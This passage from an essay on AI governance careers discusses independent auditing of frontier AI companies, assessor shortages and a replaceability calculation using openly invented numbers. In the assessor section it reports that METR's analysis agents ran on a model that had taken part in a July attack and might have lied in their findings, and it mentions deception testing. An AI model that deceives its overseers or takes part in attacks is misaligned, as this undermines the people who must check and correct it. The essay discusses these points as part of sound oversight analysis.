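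AI companies could copy parts of this without waiting for a law. They could pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. They could also follow the American rules for financial audits. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring and paying a listed company's auditor, and created a public body to inspect the auditing firms.

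METR and Transluce avoid the problem of fees by refusing payment, but they still depend on the companies they assess for access and, in part, for permission to publish. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. OpenAI did not make METR change any conclusions, but METR still warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

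### Access, secrecy and scarce people

Critics of the current arrangements think assessors should see more, but companies worry about showing them too much. An outsider with access to model weights or details of a security flaw could leak them deliberately or be hacked. Homewood and colleagues list security risks, cost and damage to a company's reputation among the drawbacks of outside reviews, but think practices from other industries can reduce these problems. OpenAI requires embedded assessors to work on its premises and devices, so they can see sensitive material without taking it away.

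Each member of Transluce's team also needs approval from OpenAI, which can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. This is a reasonable security measure, but a company could use it to exclude a tough critic. The International Atomic Energy Agency partly guards against this problem in nuclear inspections. A country may object to a particular inspector, but if repeated refusals hinder inspections, the agency's governing board can take up the matter. AI companies could similarly let someone outside management review their refusals.

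Secrecy is also a weak reason to limit assessors to models already on sale. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning. Each company received a private report and approved which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR also designed the exercise to assess whole companies at regular intervals, regardless of what they were about to release. An assessment tied to releases would have missed the model that led the July attack, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

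The shortage of qualified assessors may be harder to overcome. If each of the accord's six signatories wanted a six-person team like Apollo's, they would need 36 people at about the same time. METR's three researchers had so much material on the July attack that they handed most of the analysis to AI agents, which wrote more than a thousand pages. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. METR caught several of their errors, expected that there were more, and could not rule out that the agents had lied. More researchers or a model from a different company would have made the findings more reliable.

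Developers and assessors also recruit from each other, which spreads expertise but creates conflicts of interest. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts and on cooling-off periods. Strict rules of this kind worsen the shortage in the short term because they exclude some of the people who know the systems best.

Companies can also use a shortage of assessors as an excuse. The European code of practice lets a company go without independent evaluators if it has searched early and cannot find qualified ones. But much of the work does not require rare skills. An experienced inspector from aviation or nuclear power, the industries David Robinson wanted OpenAI to learn from, could check whether warnings reach the right people and whether staff really can stop a run. A few specialists could then concentrate on the models. Korbak, Wang and Balesni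 argued in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that safety staff see risks first but rely on outside experts to work out how to respond. If they are right, a company that restricts contact between the two groups makes both less effective.

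## What one more person changes

A governance team can matter a great deal without needing another member. OpenAI's tests for deception probably helped stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but the company might have stopped it even with one fewer tester. Someone with a job offer therefore has to estimate the counterfactual effect of taking it, which is the difference between what would happen if they took the job and what would happen if they didn't. Much of that difference depends on whom the company would hire instead.

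### If someone else would take the job

MacAskill (2013), in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, imagined a charity worker called Sophie who saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired someone slightly less good, who would have saved nine. By taking the job, Sophie saves one extra life a week, not ten. MacAskill applied this replaceability argument to harm too. An engineer at a petrochemical company does not make climate change worse if her replacement would have caused the same emissions.

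80,000 Hours, which MacAskill co-founded, used the replaceability argument in its early years and later apologized for having sometimes made it sound too simple. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* explains that an employer may find nobody else at the same salary, or the best candidate may be much better than the second best. The person who misses out also does something else, which may be good or bad. And even if half of a large harm would have happened anyway, the other half is still a large harm. 80,000 Hours worried that the simple version had put some people off very useful jobs. In its review of AI companies, it now gives replaceability little weight because it is "usually too hard to model".

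80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* examines how many jobs a field gains, on average, when one more person enters it. In a standard model of supply and demand, the answer is between zero and one. It is close to zero when the number of places is fixed, as with training posts for British barristers, and close to one when an employer hires everyone who meets a demanding standard but rarely finds such people. A governance team could be at either end. If a manager has money for exactly five people, a sixth good applicant changes only who gets the jobs. If the manager can hire anyone good enough, the extra applicant makes the team bigger.

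Replaceability also doesn't settle whether someone should take a job they consider wrong. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, who opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job making them. If George refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take the job and make more weapons. Williams thought George still had a strong reason to refuse, because the work would violate his deepest commitments. MacAskill's counterexample is Friedrich Engels, a communist who worked at his uncle's capitalist company, in a job he hated, to pay for Karl Marx's research. MacAskill thought Engels showed more integrity by taking the job than he would have by refusing it. Someone who considers frontier AI development as wrong as George considers chemical weapons may refuse a governance job even if they estimate that taking it would do more good.

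### A calculation with invented numbers

Nobody has measured the effect of one governance employee, so this example uses invented numbers. Suppose a frontier developer has a governance team of 20 whose work lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose the team also makes the company look more trustworthy than it is, which raises the chance by 0.1 points.

An average member accounts for 0.01 points of the benefit. A newcomer adds less, because other people are already doing the most important tasks. Say the newcomer adds a third of the average, and the company's second choice would do the job 80% as well. Only the remaining 20% depends on who gets the job, so taking it lowers the risk by

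0.2/20 × 1/3 × 20% ≈ 0.00067 percentage points.

If the second choice would also give the company 80% as much credibility, the harm is about 0.00033 percentage points, half the benefit. The net benefit is then also about 0.00033 points, or one chance in 300,000 of preventing the catastrophe. If the catastrophe would kill a billion people, this saves about 3,300 lives on average. A probability this small can therefore justify a career, and an equally small increase in risk is a serious harm.

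The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. All figures are percentage points, rounded.

| Situation | Benefit | Harm | Net effect on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.00067 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 lower |
| The team's credibility adds 0.3 points of risk, not 0.1 | 0.00067 | 0.00100 | 0.00033 higher |
| The same harmful team, but any hire would lend the same credibility | 0.00067 | 0 | 0.00067 lower |
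| Original team, but the newcomer is well known and the second choice would lend half as much credibility | 0.00067 | 0.00083 | 0.00017 higher |
| Original team, but the post would otherwise stay empty | 0.00333 | 0.00167 | 0.00167 lower |
| The team changes no decisions | 0 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 higher |

In the original example, replaceability cuts both the benefit and the harm to a fifth, so the benefit is still twice the harm. On the more harmful team, it cuts both by the same proportion, so the job still does net harm. If the replacement would produce the same fraction of the benefit as of the harm, the fact that "someone else would do it" can't turn a harmful job into a good one.

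The answer changes when replaceability affects the benefit and the harm differently. Few outsiders know who wrote a particular threshold or ran a particular test, so an unknown analyst may lend the company no more credibility than the second choice would. In that case the harm happens whoever gets the job, and a better analyst reduces risk even on a team that does more harm than good. A famous safety researcher also gives the company a well-known name, which the second choice can't supply, and in the table this is enough to make the hire slightly harmful even on a useful team. Well-known people should therefore worry more than junior applicants about lending credibility.

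Taking a post that would otherwise stay empty has five times the effect of taking one that someone else would fill, and if the team is harmful, the harm is five times as large too. Applicants usually won't know which case they are in. For the original team, if there is a 50% chance that the post would stay empty, the expected net benefit is 0.001 points, halfway between the two cases.

If the team doesn't change the company's decisions, hiring a more talented person doesn't reduce risk. At best the hire makes no difference, because anyone else in the job would have lent the company the same credibility. Someone who could make the team influential is an exception, but an applicant should want evidence that this is possible, such as a promised vote on releases.

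The calculation still leaves out what the person who didn't get the job does next. *Replaceability with differing priorities* adds a term for each further move, since that person may displace someone else, who displaces another. Suppose the second choice instead fills an empty post at an outside assessor and lowers the risk by 0.002 points there, six times the newcomer's net effect in the original example. If the second choice trains more powerful models, the term is negative. An applicant can rarely predict these moves, so there is good reason to doubt that any such estimate is accurate to the third decimal place.

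### Evidence on the inputs

The most public search to fill a post like this began in December 2025. Rogelberg (2025) reported in *OpenAI is hiring a ‘head of preparedness’ with a $550,000 salary* that OpenAI was offering $555,000 a year plus shares. Sam Altman warned applicants that the job would be stressful. On February 3 he announced that OpenAI had hired Dylan Scandinaro from an AI safety team at Anthropic (Tang, *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire*).

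OpenAI filled the post less than six weeks after Altman advertised it, so it probably would not have stayed empty for long if Scandinaro had said no. But The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* reported that Altman called him "by far the best candidate". If Altman meant this, the second choice would have been well below 80% as good, and Scandinaro's decision mattered more than the one in the example. Anthropic lost a safety researcher when he moved, which offsets part of OpenAI's gain.

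Even an excellent senior hire's impact depends on what the company does next. Six months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, though OpenAI denied this.

High pay suggests that good candidates are scarce, but it also makes a company more likely to find somebody. Some of the people it attracts don't worry much about catastrophe. Such a person might write an equally competent safety report but be quicker to accept a weak argument in it, so comparing skills alone can understate what a worried applicant adds.

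Unvested shares affect the calculation because they can keep people in a job longer. Suppose an employee joins a team with influence, the team loses that influence after two years, and the employee stays two more years because some shares have not vested. The last row of the table applies to those two extra years. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic two months before his shares vested shows that people can give up the money, but one case doesn't show how many do.

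The weakest input to the estimate is how much a new hire adds compared with the average team member. No company has published anything that would show whether a twenty-first governance researcher adds a tenth as much as the average of the other 20, a third as much, or more than any of them. A candidate can get a rough idea by asking which specific task nobody on the team has time to do.

### Later careers

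A job can also matter because of what it leads to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three years at a frontier developer makes someone 10% better at a later job outside, where they would otherwise lower the risk by 0.003 points. The extra 0.0003 points is almost as large as the net effect of the company job in the original example.

Jade Leung's career after OpenAI supports this argument. She helped to set up the UK's AI Security Institute, and served as its chief technology officer and as an AI adviser to the prime minister. She left both full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and is now the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce. Daniel Kokotajlo co-wrote the influential AI 2027 report after leaving OpenAI.

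80,000 Hours chose these two examples to encourage other staff to use their influence, and people who did something impressive after leaving are much easier to find than those who didn't. Other safety leaders left OpenAI for competing AI companies. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* mentions John Schulman, who led alignment work and moved to Anthropic in August 2024, and Lilian Weng, the safety lead, who left that November. By early 2025 both were at Thinking Machines, an AI startup founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer. They may have done useful safety work there, but their skills stayed inside the industry.

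A fair test would follow everyone who joined a governance team in a given year, including those who stayed or left AI altogether. It would also need a comparison group, because someone able to become OpenAI's governance lead might have reached a senior government post by another route.

How soon someone can use the experience matters too. One expert surveyed by 80,000 Hours noted that if powerful AI arrives early, people have less time to climb to positions of influence. Spending five years at a company before moving into government makes sense only if the important decisions are more than five years away. Another expert liked the idea of alternating between companies and outside organizations, because each gives a different perspective, and warned about the comfort of staying and "continually getting promoted".

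### The same person outside a company

A company job with a positive effect can still be the wrong choice if the applicant could do more good elsewhere. Being hard to replace doesn't make it the right choice either. *There are at least four ways of thinking about replaceability* describes someone who picks a less important job just because nobody else could do it.

People in government can have a different kind of influence, by helping to write workable rules and get agencies to apply them. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that this is often harder than thinking of good ideas. For example, Congress passed major opioid laws in 2016 and 2018, but they mainly dealt with prescriptions while illegal fentanyl was driving the rise in deaths, which continued through 2022. AI rules could become outdated in the same way. Fairly junior staff can have influence because politicians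 rely on people who understand the subject, and a job at an AI company is one way to show that understanding.

But most US federal jobs require citizenship, many are open only to supporters of one party, and staff often burn out. 80,000 Hours doesn't generally recommend starting in a low-level civil service job, because promotion is slow. It also thinks government work carries a higher risk of accidental harm than most other governance careers. A bad law is harder to reverse than a bad company practice or think tank report. Officials can also give the impression that a danger is being managed when it isn't, so the credibility term still belongs in the calculation for someone who leaves industry for government.

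Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and does its own research on frontier models. It can compare companies, which a company's own staff would struggle to do credibly. It found that two leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. It can also take its findings directly to the prime minister. Its directors wrote to him on November 29, 2026, and his office published the letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). An analyst at a company may need several managers' approval before anyone in government sees a similar warning.

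The institute has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, so it works closely with a company whose models it may have to criticize. In August, Kahn (2026) asked in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute* whether the institute was reducing AI's risks or creating new ones. Testing dangerous systems can lead to accidents at any employer.

Think tanks such as GovAI and RAND usually give researchers more freedom to publish than a company does. Many also hire people who can't work for the US government because they aren't citizens. But even a good think tank report achieves nothing until an official or a company acts on it. Outside assessors such as METR and Apollo Research are closer to the models, and their findings can affect a company directly, though the assessors rely on that company for access.

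One more applicant tends to make more difference in outside posts because they pay less. Government bodies can't match what AI companies offer, so they have more trouble recruiting, and their second choice may be much weaker or may not exist. The shortage of assessors also suggests that outside posts are hard to fill. If an applicant would lower the risk by 0.002 points in an outside post that would otherwise stay empty, the whole reduction is due to them. If they would lower it by the same amount at a company whose second choice is 80% as good, they would add only 0.0004 points, so the company job would need to reduce risk five times as much to match the outside post. A job testing unreleased models might do that, because outside posts may not offer the same access, but a job that mainly produces policy papers probably wouldn't.

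### Questions to ask before accepting

A candidate can't fill in the table accurately, but a few questions would show which row is closest.

- What will you do if I say no? 80,000 Hours suggests asking employers this directly. "We'll hire the next person on the list" and "we'll drop the project" imply very different effects.
- Who receives my work? A risk assessment that goes to the people who approve releases can change a decision. One that goes only to the communications team mostly affects how the company looks. The candidate can ask for the last three pieces of work the team delivered, and what each recipient did with them.
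- Who can overrule it, and does anyone else find out? Executives will usually have the final say. It still makes a difference whether they must give written reasons and whether the board or an outside assessor sees the disagreement.
- What may I publish, and who decides? Besides the number of refused papers, useful details include how long reviews take and whether a former employee may discuss unpublished findings. A candidate should get any special permission in writing before signing, since the company has less reason to grant it afterwards.
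- What would make me leave? The answer is most useful if the candidate writes it down before starting and gives it to a friend outside the company. "If safety stops being a priority" is too vague, because a loyal employee can always find a sign that it hasn't. "If a model crosses a threshold and the company releases it without the safeguards it promised" is better, and so is "if a year passes and I can't name a decision that my team changed".
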